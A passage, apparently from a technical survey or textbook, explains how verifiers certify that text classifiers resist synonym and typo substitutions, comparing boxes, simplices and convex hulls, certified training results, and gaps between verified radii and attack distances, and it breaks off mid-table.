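The verifiers in the previous sections take a continuous region as input, but a list of allowed substitutes defines a finite set of texts. A verifier therefore has to enclose the embeddings of all these texts in a region. The proof fails if the margin is negative anywhere in that region, even at a point that corresponds to no text.

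### Four words in a plane

Suppose a text consists of the single word "best", with the substitutes "finest", "better" and "greatest", and each embedding has only two numbers, x and y. The numbers here are invented:

| Word | x | y | Margin 2 − x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| finest | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| better | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| greatest | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The smallest margin is 1, so the classifier is robust on this list.

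The smallest box around the words runs from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate, here from 0 to 4 in both. The margin is −2 at the corner (4, 0), so a verifier that uses the box cannot prove robustness. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the words, is a tighter region. Here it is a quadrilateral with the four words as its corners. It covers only a quarter of the box's area, but it still includes points other than the four words.

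A ball around "best" must have a radius of about 5.7 to reach "greatest". A ball with a fixed radius of 2.5 would include "finest" and "better" but miss "greatest". It would also include "worst" if that word's embedding were (1, −1). Opposites are often close together in ordinary word embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

| Region | Area | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the four words | 4 | 1 |
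| Box around the four words | 16 | −2 |
| Ball of radius 2.5 around "best" | 19.6 | −1.5 |
| Ball around "best" that reaches "greatest" | 100.5 | −6 |

The margin in this example is linear, so ReLUs add no error, and whether the proof succeeds depends only on the shape of the region.

### Limiting the number of replacements

In a longer text, a box around the embeddings allows every word to change at once. That is too much if the claim concerns only a few replacements. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore use a region they call a simplex. For at most one replacement, its corners are the original text and every version with one word replaced. For up to δ replacements, they move each of the other corners δ times as far from the original text x₀:

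**corner = x₀ + δ(p − x₀), where p is a version with one word replaced.**

This region contains every text with up to δ replacements. For example, if two replacements change the embeddings by d₁ and d₂, the resulting text is x₀ + d₁ + d₂, halfway between the corners x₀ + 2d₁ and x₀ + 2d₂.

The stretched corners usually correspond to no text, so the simplex also loses precision. For example, a 20-word message might have a linear margin of 2, where replacing one particular word lowers the margin by 0.5 and replacing any other word lowers it by 0.1. With up to three replacements, the worst text has a margin of 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. The simplex gives 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is lower but still enough for a proof. The box gives −0.4 at best, because it allows all 20 words to change. If the claim covered up to 20 replacements, the box would be better, because the simplex would give 2 − 20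 × 0.5 = −8.

Huang and colleagues run every corner of the simplex through the first layer and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges are exact for the whole simplex if the layer computes weighted sums and then applies an activation function that never decreases. They then use interval bound propagation to carry the ranges through the remaining layers.

### Training a classifier for its own proof

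In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues used boxes and allowed every word to change. Their main test was IMDB, a collection of film reviews that can run to hundreds of words. Each word had up to eight substitutes, taken from "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. At test time, a language model also removed substitutes that made the text much less likely, but the median review still had 10³¹ versions.

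Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would be simpler and would automatically make the classifier robust, but words with opposite meanings would also share an embedding, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead trained networks to be provable with interval bounds. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set:

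**(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper bound on the loss over all substitutions.**

Interval bound propagation gives the upper bound. For the film reviews, κ was 0.8. The boxes started at the original embeddings and grew to full size during training. For a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every short run of words, using full-size boxes from the start lowered the share of reviews with a proven correct label by about five percentage points.

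The network also learned to transform the word vectors before the verifier drew the boxes. The four-word example shows why this helps. If x and y are replaced with s = x − y + 1 and t = x + y, the embeddings become (1, 0), (2, 3), (0, 3) and (1, 8), and the margin becomes 3 − s. The new box limits s to at most 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1, the same as the convex hull gives. Jia and colleagues trained convolutional networks without a learned transformation of this kind, and none had a proven correct label on more than 52.2% of the reviews used for development.

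### Proved, or only unbroken

Jia and colleagues also attacked the networks with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of 60 altered versions of a review over 40 rounds. They compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly reworded copies of each review to the training data. The results below are for the convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews.

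| Training | Correct label survived the attack | Correct label proved for all substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews on which the network is robust lies between the values in the two columns. The gap leaves 8 of the 1,000 reviews undecided for certified training and 349 for data augmentation. The often-quoted figures of 75%, 35% and 8% come from the attack column, and only the first network has a proven share close to its attack figure.

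The two measures differ even more on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When a simple network that adds up word vectors was trained with data augmentation, 68.5% of the examples survived the attack, but interval bounds proved only 7.7% robust. With certified training, the figures were 75.0% and 72.7%. The network trained with data augmentation may be almost as robust as the one with certified training, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

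Certified training made the networks less accurate on unchanged texts. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network, and on SNLI from 83% to 79%. The certified network reached only 86% even on the reviews it had trained on, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. But checking 1,000 reviews by computing the bounds took only 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

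The proofs apply to a slightly restricted task. Jia and colleagues deleted every word that was missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary. These words had no substitutes, so a network could have become provably robust just by relying on them.

### Checking every version

Huang and colleagues used short texts and allowed few changes, so they could run the network on every allowed version of each text. They counted a text as robust if the network labeled every version correctly, which gave them the exact number of robust texts.

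The film reviews were single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Replacing up to three words with synonyms gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence. In a second test, changing up to three letters to neighbouring letters on the keyboard gave up to 1,436,026 versions. The attack was HotFlip, which uses the slope of the loss to choose replacements.

| Training | Typos: survived attack | Typos: survived every version | Synonyms: survived attack | Synonyms: survived every version |
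|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| On attacked texts | 74.9% | 25.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Training on attacked texts made the network look as robust to typos as certified training did, but HotFlip had missed a damaging typo for 49% of the sentences. One such typo changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" and turned the label from negative to positive. Synonyms gave far fewer versions to search, and HotFlip found most of the damaging ones.

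The exhaustive check also measures how incomplete the interval bounds are. With ordinary training, 69.8% of the sentences kept the correct label under every allowed synonym replacement, but the bounds proved this for fewer than half of all sentences, so at least about a fifth were robust but unproven. With certified training, the bounds proved nearly as many sentences robust as the exhaustive check did, using about as much computation as two runs of the network per sentence. Certified training again lowered accuracy on unchanged texts, from 84.8% to 81.7% in the synonym test and from 79.8% to 74.2% in the typo test.

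Huang and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks were hard to verify because synonyms often have distant embeddings, which makes the simplex large. When they switched to counter-fitted vectors, the share of provable sentences rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for ordinary training and a single replacement. The exhaustive check also improved, so the gain came partly from more robust networks and partly from tighter bounds. All of these networks had a single convolutional layer.

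### Using the word list directly

With linear bounds, a verifier can avoid enclosing the words in a region at the last step. Backward substitution ends with a linear lower bound on the margin:

**m ≥ a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + … + aₙ·vₙ + d,**

where vᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, find the smallest value of such a bound over all texts with at most δ replacements. They use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let B(i, j) be the lowest possible sum of the first i terms with at most j replacements. The word at position i either stays or changes, so

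**B(i, j) = the smaller of B(i − 1, j) + aᵢ·(original word) and B(i − 1, j − 1) + the lowest aᵢ·(substitute).**

If j is 0, only the first option is available. The final bound is B(n, δ) + d.

For the 20-word message with up to three replacements, this gives exactly 1.3, compared with 0.5 from the simplex. If each word has five substitutes, there are 147,351 permitted texts, but the calculation needs only about 80 values of B. It uses only real words, so it never combines the first coordinate of one synonym with the second coordinate of another. The remaining error comes from the linear bounds on the neurons.

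Xu and colleagues also wrote software that derives linear bounds automatically. Earlier researchers had worked out the bounds by hand for each type of network. The software takes any network built from supported operations and combines the bounds for the individual operations.

### Networks that read one word at a time

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and stores what it has read in a vector called the hidden state. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which multiply stored numbers to control how much of each to keep. To bound such a product, Jia and colleagues multiply the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and take the smallest and largest results. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the stored number between −1 and 2, the product lies between −0.6 and 1.2. After certified training, their LSTM was proven to label 63.0% of the film reviews correctly, compared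 with 74.2% for the convolutional network. They suggest that errors in the bounds grow over many steps.

In 2021, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification), a verifier for LSTMs. Its users describe the permitted edits as small rewriting rules, which can also change the length of a text. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that ARC saves work by storing the hidden states of texts that begin in the same way. If two versions differ only in their last word, the network processes the rest only once. ARC then encloses groups of hidden states in boxes and passes the boxes on to the next word. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that this works well for up to two replacements and much less well for more.

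Boxes can grow from word to word even when the true states do not. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) illustrates this with a hidden state of two numbers. At each step the network turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds an input that may vary by up to ε/2 in each coordinate. The state never gets longer than about 4.7ε. But a box turned by 45 degrees only fits inside a larger upright box, so even after the shrinking, the box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. After 20 words, each side extends 93ε from the centre, and after 100 words about 200 million ε.

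Gated networks can behave similarly. The same paper gives an example of an LSTM with two hidden units whose true states vary only in proportion to ε, while the width of the interval box approaches a value of at least 0.94 for every positive ε. In the gated recurrent networks that Xie and Alanwar trained, the boxes stopped being informative after a few dozen words.

Mamba, a newer type of network for long texts, avoids this error. It multiplies each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term, without mixing the numbers. Xie and Alanwar proved that boxes then lose no precision from one word to the next, provided the verifier already has boxes for the factors and the new terms. Those boxes can be loose, and they were in networks with ordinary training.

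### Bounds on derivatives

Another way to limit the effect of a replacement is to limit how steeply the network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud calculate a growth bound matrix M, in which each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the size of the derivative of output i with respect to input j, anywhere in the region. If the inputs change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on (here δ stands for a change in an input, no longer for a number of replacements), then

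**change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …**

This bound ignores the direction of each change. In the four-word example, both derivatives of the margin have size 1, and "greatest" differs from "best" by 4 in each coordinate. The bound therefore allows the margin to drop by 8, although the two changes cancel and the margin stays at 2.

Bouri and Saoud add the entries of M to the training loss, which pushes the network towards smaller derivatives. On IMDB, their convolutional network reached 90.2% accuracy on unchanged reviews and 84.3% under the PSO attack, compared with 81.7% and 75.9% for interval training. For a bidirectional LSTM, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds instead of almost five minutes.

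The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is the share of reviews on which one attack failed. They do not report how many reviews their bound proves robust. The comparison with interval training is therefore between two attack results, although Jia and colleagues also had proofs for nearly all the reviews on which the attack failed. For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud calculate M only for the last step in each direction, so M alone does not limit the effect of replacing a word in the middle of a review.

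Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add bounds T on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope itself changes. The limit on the change in an output becomes

**Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.**

The second sum is never negative, so for a given network this limit is never tighter than the first one. It can help only if the network is trained to have small second derivatives. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are already zero within each piece, and the team used the smooth function tanh in its convolutional network instead.

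The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten subjects, which would be 23.4 percentage points above the 67.3% for the growth bound matrix. This too is accuracy under the PSO attack, and Bouri and colleagues measured it only on texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network classified 63.3% of unchanged texts correctly, so about 57% of all texts kept a correct label under attack. The 67.3% matches the figure in the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts as a random sample. If that sample included texts the network already got wrong, the newer method did about ten percentage points worse under attack.

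## What does it mean when a word lies outside the verified radius but the label stays the same?

The verifier has no proof for points beyond the verified radius, so they may keep the label or change it. An unchanged label there is consistent with the certificate but does not extend it. Running the classifier on the new text shows the label for that text only, while verifying a larger radius would require a proof for every point within it.

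A word that doesn't change the label can lie outside the verified radius for three reasons. The verifier's bounds may be too loose. The network may be more sensitive in some other direction, which limits the radius in all directions. Or the points where the label changes may not be embeddings of any words.

### What a word's position shows

| Where the replacement word lies | What follows from its position | What an unchanged label adds |
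|---|---|---|
| Inside the verified radius | The label stays the same | Nothing, since the proof covers this word |
| Between the verified radius and the attack distance | Nothing | This text keeps its label, but other points at the same distance may not |
| Beyond the attack distance | Some nearer input changes the label, so no sound verifier can certify a radius this large | This text keeps its label, although no verified radius can reach it |

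We would learn more if the label changed. A change inside the verified radius would mean that the verifier was wrong or that someone had measured the distance incorrectly. If the word lay between the verified radius and the smallest known attack distance, the change would give us a smaller attack distance.

The example network from the earlier sections has one input x and the margin m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). Suppose the original word is at x = 0 and its replacement is at x = 0.9. Boxes verify a radius of 0.6 and the triangle relaxation verifies 0.7, so the replacement is outside both. At radius 0.9, the lower bound on the margin is −0.3 with boxes and −0.1 with triangles. The replacement's actual margin is 0.6 − 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.5, and no value of x changes the label.

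The test at 0.9 could not have shown that the whole range is safe. If the constant in the margin were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the word at 0.9 would still keep the label, with a margin of 0.35. But the margin would be negative between 0.45 and 0.55, so a word at 0.5 would change the label even though it is closer to the original.

### Loose bounds

In the example network, the word at 0.9 has no proof only because the bounds are loose. The single split at x = 0 described earlier removes the problem at any radius.

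For a real classifier, one can measure the looseness when there are few enough texts to test them all. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for small convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. They tested every version of a text with one character inserted, deleted or replaced, up to 85,686 versions for a news item. They compared the results with those of two sound methods, interval bound propagation and their own, LipsLev. LipsLev calculates the most that one edit can change the margin and divides the margin by that number. If the margin is 2.5 and an edit can change it by at most 1, the verified radius is two edits.

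| Texts | Correct label under every one-character edit | Proved with intervals | Proved with LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% |
| Fake-News (articles) | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% |

Interval bounds failed to verify more than half of the robust news items, and LipsLev failed to verify more than a third. Both methods verified nearly all of the robust Fake-News articles, although the team tested only 50 articles from that set. The interval method took slightly longer than testing every version, because it has to run each version through the first layers before it can compute bounds. LipsLev needed about a hundredth of a second or less for each text.

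With two edits, the exhaustive test took too long. LipsLev proved 13.93% of the AG News items, and an attack failed on 46.47%, so about 32.5% remained undecided. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this share the certification gap, meaning the correctly classified inputs that have neither a certificate nor a known attack at a given distance.

The gap can widen as a transformer gets deeper. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced one word at a time in ten short Yelp reviews. They tried the whole vocabulary, so their attack distance is the exact distance to the nearest word that changes the label. The table gives averages for straight-line distance.

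| Layers | Verified radius | Attack distance | Verified radius as a share of attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The team tried every word closer than the attack distance, and none changed the label. The verifier could prove this only out to the verified radius, which is smaller. Points between the words, which the verifier must also cover, may explain some of the gap. But in deeper networks the attack distance hardly changed while the verified radius fell to about a seventh of its earlier size, which suggests that the verifier's bounds became looser.

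Liu and colleagues later tightened the bounds on the products inside attention layers. On six-layer transformers, their method verified radii up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did for the same networks. The same word in the same network can therefore lie outside the radius verified by the earlier method but inside the radius verified by the later one.

### A dangerous direction elsewhere

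Even exact bounds can leave harmless words outside the radius. In the four-word example of the previous section, "best" is at (0, 0) and the margin is 2 − x + y. The margin falls fastest towards the lower right and reaches zero at (1, −1), so the maximal safe radius is the straight-line distance to that point, √2, or about 1.41. Because the margin is linear, a verifier that uses linear bounds finds this radius exactly.

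All three substitutes lie farther away, with "finest" and "better" at a distance of 2.24 and "greatest" at 5.66. They keep the label because they lie in other directions, where the margin falls more slowly or rises.

More computation cannot enlarge the certified ball in this case. A verifier that uses the convex hull of the words instead of a ball can still prove all four at once.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a similar situation for a classifier of toxic comments. If the range of possible scores includes zero, some change within the permitted distance flips the label, yet the classifier may be right under most other changes. Such a flip is guaranteed only if the range is exact. Thapliyal treats interval bounds as exact for linear recurrent networks, but they are not always exact. In Xie and Alanwar's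 linear example of a rotating hidden state, the interval bounds grow without limit while the true states stay small.

### Points that match no word

If the word "worst" had the embedding (1, −1), the radius of 1.41 around "best" would reflect a real danger. If the vocabulary had no word in that part of the plane, the radius would be the same, but nobody could write a text that changes the label. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, a network verified in embedding space can fail on the continuous region and still be robust on every list of real words, since the vectors that change its label may not correspond to any real words.

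When each vector stands for a single word, one can look up which words lie near a counterexample. This is harder when a vector stands for a whole sentence, as in the safeNLP benchmark, where each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers. Casadio and colleagues explain that these vectors cannot be converted back into sentences, which makes it difficult to know what sentences a region contains.

### "Strange", "odd" and "timeless"

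La Malfa and colleagues measured both sides of the gap for a range of networks and embeddings. They trained more than 20 classifiers, all either three-layer convolutional networks or LSTMs with 256 hidden neurons per gate. They chose basic designs to measure robustness without special tuning. The texts came from two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST, and two of news, AG News and NEWS.

Two existing tools computed the verified radii, CNN-Cert for the convolutional networks and POPQORN for the LSTMs. Both enclose the activation functions between linear bounds.

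The attack distance comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each move replaces a word with one of its 1,000 or 10,000 nearest neighbours. The search favours positions where replacements have lowered the classifier's confidence most, and a filter removes words that do not fit the grammar.

In the illustration with the word "strange", "odd" lies within the verified radius and "timeless" lies between that radius and the attack distance. The maximal safe radius is somewhere in the same gap, so "timeless" may be inside or outside it. If it is inside, the substitution is safe but unproven. If it is outside, the substitution may still be safe, because the maximal safe radius is set by the nearest point in any direction where the label changes, and "timeless" may lie in a different direction.

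For single replacements on IMDB with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average verified radius was 0.018 of the embedding diameter and the average attack distance was 0.951. The average attack distance is inflated, as it was for the short reviews in the first section, because 94.9% of the words had no known harmful replacement and their distances were counted as the full diameter. This makes almost the whole space appear undecided.

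The appendix also gives the average for the remaining words as 0.39, which is 0.055 of the diameter of 7.07. Counting 94.9% of the words as 1 and 5.1% as 0.055 gives about 0.95, the published figure. The table repeats the calculation for the other datasets, again with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, and gives all distances as shares of the diameter.

| Dataset | Verified radius | Words with a harmful replacement found | Attack distance for those words | Published average |
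|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.055 | 0.951 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.062 | 0.898 |
| SST | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.054 | 0.646 |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.057 | 0.679 |

Where the search succeeded, the attack distance hardly differs between datasets. On IMDB it is about three times the average verified radius. This comparison is rough, because the verified radii are averages over all words, and the words with successful attacks are probably more sensitive than most. For words where the search failed, the full diameter is a placeholder and not a proven limit, because there may be a harmful word that the search never sampled or that the grammar filter removed.

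The verified radii are also hard to interpret. In the LSTMs, they were smallest for the first words of a text and tended to grow for later ones. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks are less robust to changes at the beginning, because the first word influences every later step. But the verifier also has to carry a bound on the first word through every later step, and the bound can become looser each time. The smaller radii could therefore come from lower robustness, looser bounds or both.

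For some texts, no word can lie outside the verified radius. With a ten-dimensional embedding trained together with the classifier, the radius on some IMDB reviews was larger than the diameter of the embedding space, which proved those reviews safe against any single-word change. Such proofs were possible with small embeddings and long texts, and they cover one replacement at a time.

### Safe changes that are unsafe together

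Suppose a text has the margin

**1 − 0.6a − 0.6b,**

where a is 1 if one particular word changes and 0 if it does not, and b does the same for another word. Changing either word alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so both tests find the same label as before. Changing both gives −0.2, and the label changes.

For the same reason, the result of testing one replacement applies only to the text in which it was tested. In a text that already contains the changed word b, the margin starts at 0.4, and the replacement that was harmless in the original flips the label. With the word lists in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, one IMDB review has 10²⁷¹ versions, and each run of the classifier checks only one of them.

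The certified distance also shrinks when more words may vary. If a and b can take any value up to a limit, the margin stays positive for limits up to 1/0.6 = 1.67 when only one varies and 1/1.2 = 0.83 when both do. La Malfa and colleagues found almost the same proportion on AG News with GloVe vectors. Measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the average verified radius was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five.

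Exhaustive tests show that combined replacements are more dangerous, though looser bounds could also contribute to these figures. Yang and colleagues drew 200 test texts from each of several collections and ran every permitted combination of up to four replacements, choosing from the five closest synonyms at each position. One of the classifiers was BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters. The table gives the share of texts for which no combination produced a wrong label.

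| Replacements allowed | Short film reviews (MR), BERT | Short film reviews (MR), LSTM | Long film reviews (IMDB), BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 80.0% | 64.0% | 87.3% |
| Up to 2 | 60.0% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| Up to 3 | 43.5% | 28.0% | 61.5% |
| Up to 4 | 32.5% | 22.0% | Not reported |

For 20% of the short reviews, BERT gave the right label after every one-word replacement but a wrong label after at least one two-word replacement. Testing only one-word replacements would have missed these errors.

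### Settling the open cases

If the question concerns one particular text, running the classifier on it gives the answer. Running it on every text in a short list gives a proof for that list. This works for networks that are too large for most verifiers, as long as only a few words may change at once. For short film reviews that BERT classified correctly throughout, checking took 0.24 seconds on average with one replacement and 46 seconds with up to four. For long reviews, it took 3 seconds with one replacement and almost two hours with up to three.

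Yang and colleagues suggest testing the most sensitive positions first, to find a harmful text early if one exists. Trying every vocabulary entry is feasible at one position but rarely at two or more together. The 50-dimensional GloVe vocabulary has 400,003 entries, so two positions allow 1.6 × 10¹¹ combinations.

A claim about a whole region needs a better bound. When loose bounds limit the verified radius, optimised slopes, splits and joint relaxations can all enlarge it, as the single split does in the example network, but not beyond the maximal safe radius. If the limit comes from a direction in which the label soon changes, or from a point that corresponds to no word, verification requires a perturbation set that follows the actual words more closely, such as their convex hull or the list of words itself.

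An attack narrows the gap from the other side by searching for substitutions that change the label, and small verified radii can help choose which words to test. La Malfa and colleagues found the harmful swap of "many" for "worst", mentioned in the first section, by testing substitutions at a word with a small verified radius. LIME, a common tool for explaining classifiers, had not marked "many" as important.

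Shi and colleagues tested this use of the radius on 100 sentences from SST, where people have rated each word from very negative to very positive. They scored each word from 0 to 2 by how far its rating is from neutral. The words with the smallest verified radius averaged 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking by attack distance separated the words less clearly, with averages of 0.45 and 0.24. So a verified radius can be far too small and still rank the words of a sentence usefully.

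*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* also gives a formula for a distance within which a label change must exist, based on a limit on how sharply the network's output can curve, so no search is needed to prove it. If that distance, or the distance to a counterexample found by searching the embedding space, is smaller than the distance to the replacement word, no certified ball around the original can include the replacement. The remaining options are to run the network on the text with the replacement or to verify a region of another shape.

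## Why do verified radii shrink in high-dimensional embeddings?

La Malfa and colleagues trained classifiers of short film reviews using word embeddings with 5 to 100 dimensions. The average verified radius, as a share of the embedding's diameter, fell from 0.278 with 5 dimensions to 0.002 with 100. A fall like this can come from the way distance is measured, a more fragile network or a looser verifier.

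### How many numbers can change

A 100-word text with 300 numbers per word has 30,000 coordinates, about ten times as many as a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072. The perturbation set has all 30,000 dimensions if every word may vary, but only 300, fewer than the image, if just one word may vary. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests of single replacements, only 5 to 100 coordinates could change, however long the review was.

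### The radius of a linear score

The effect of dimension is easiest to see when the margin is linear. Let M be the margin at the original text and w₁ to wₙ the weights of the n coordinates that may change. In a box of radius r, the worst point moves every coordinate by r in whichever direction lowers the margin. In a ball of radius r, the worst point lies straight along the weight vector. The margin reaches zero at

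**box radius = M / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)**

**Euclidean radius = M / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²),**

where "Euclidean" refers to straight-line distance. The margin 2 − x + y from the four-word example has weights of −1 and 1, so its box radius is 1, compared with the Euclidean radius of √2 found earlier.

Now suppose that all n weights are equal and that the weight vector has length 1 for every n. Each weight is then 1/√n, and the weights add up to √n. With M = 1, the radii are as follows:

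| Coordinates that may change | Example | Box radius | Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One word, 5 numbers | 0.447 | 1 |
| 100 | One word, 100 numbers | 0.100 | 1 |
| 300 | One word, 300 numbers | 0.058 | 1 |
| 3,072 | A small colour image | 0.018 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 100 words, 300 numbers each | 0.006 | 1 |

The box radius falls as 1/√n because small changes to many coordinates add up. The Euclidean radius stays the same, but a change of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over n coordinates moves each by only 1/√n. The effect is weaker when the weights are unequal, and it disappears if a single coordinate determines the margin.

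A fixed length is a reasonable assumption for an untrained network. Training usually starts from random weights, which are made smaller for neurons with more inputs so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that many ReLU networks with such weights behave like the linear example. The derivatives of a score with respect to the inputs form a vector whose length does not depend on n, while the sum of their absolute values grows as √n. The proof does not cover trained networks.

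The radius also depends on how much of the text may vary. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies this by confining attacks to part of the input space. If all 30,000 weights of the 100-word text are equal, limiting the changes to one word makes the box radius 100 times as large and the Euclidean radius 10 times as large. For the same network, a certificate for one word can therefore have a much larger radius than a certificate for the whole text.

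### A box around a ball

In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 17 times as far when n = 300. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and about 10⁻²⁸ of it in fifty. A verifier that replaces the ball with the box must therefore prove the property for a far larger set.

This can make the verified radius shrink even when the maximal safe radius does not. Take a network with n inputs, all 0 for the original text, and the margin

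**m = 1 − (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)) / √n.**

Within a ball of radius r, the ReLUs add up to at most r√n, and they reach this maximum when every input is r/√n. The margin then falls by r, so the maximal safe radius is 1 for every n.

A verifier that uses the triangle relaxation first bounds each input between −r and r, so the upper side of each triangle is (xᵢ + r)/2. Over the ball, the xᵢ terms lower the bound on the margin by at most r/2, but the constants lower it by another r√n/2. The verified radius is therefore 2/(1 + √n), which is 0.62 for n = 5, 0.18 for n = 100 and 0.11 for n = 300.

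*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of such linear bounds but computes the constant for the ball instead of the box. In this example, ReLU(xᵢ) equals xᵢ/2 + |xᵢ|/2. The absolute values add up to at most r√n in the ball but can reach rn in the box. The constant part of the loss drops from r√n/2 to r/2, and the verified radius becomes 1, which is exact.

Boxes around synonyms also fit more loosely as the dimension grows. Suppose a synonym differs from the original word by 0.1 in each of 300 coordinates, up in half and down in the other half, and every weight is 0.05. The changes cancel, so substituting the synonym doesn't change the margin. But the box contains a point with only the 150 decreases, where the margin is 150 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.75 lower. With 10 coordinates, the drop would be only 0.025. The convex hull of the two words would avoid this error, but Casadio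 and colleagues note that computing convex hulls precisely is infeasible in high dimensions. They instead rotate the box to fit the embedded sentences more closely.

### Five embedding sizes

The table gives La Malfa and colleagues' results for SST, the dataset of short movie reviews. The classifiers learned these embeddings during training in the Keras software library. Each radius is the average of about 2,500 single-word measurements from 100 texts.

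| Numbers per word | Verified Euclidean radius | As a share of the diameter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.278 | 75.0% |
| 10 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 75.6% |
| 25 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 75.7% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 81.1% |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 81.8% |

Part of the fall in the third column comes from dividing the radius by the diameter. La Malfa and colleagues scale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so the diameter is √n and grows from 2.2 to 10. Without the division, the radius falls 27-fold instead of about 120-fold.

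The geometry of the linear example does not explain the 27-fold fall, since the Euclidean radius there is constant. The verifier may explain some of it, because La Malfa and colleagues start their bounds from a box around the ball. Enclosing the ball once could account for a fall of up to √20, or about 4.5 times, between 5 and 100 dimensions. Looser bounds in later layers and differences between the networks would then account for the remaining factor of about six.

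The trend is also less regular elsewhere. On the long IMDB reviews, the radius for Keras embeddings, before division by the diameter, rose from 1.36 with 5 dimensions to 2.13 with 10, then fell to 0.31 with 100, while accuracy stayed between 77.8% and 78.9%. With GloVe vectors, going from 50 to 100 dimensions almost halved the undivided radius on SST, from 0.053 to 0.028 (published as shares of the diameter, 0.007 and 0.002). But the radius hardly changed on IMDB (0.133 and 0.127), and it rose from 0.013 to 0.018 on the NEWS collection. For GloVe vectors made from Twitter posts, the main results list a radius of 0.0 on SST with 100 dimensions, but the appendix lists it as "NaN", meaning the calculation produced no valid number.

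For AG News, the team measured distance as the largest change in any coordinate, so the diameter is 1 for every embedding and needs no correction. They also tested counter-fitted vectors.

| Embedding | Ordinary: radius | Ordinary: accuracy | Counter-fitted: radius | Counter-fitted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
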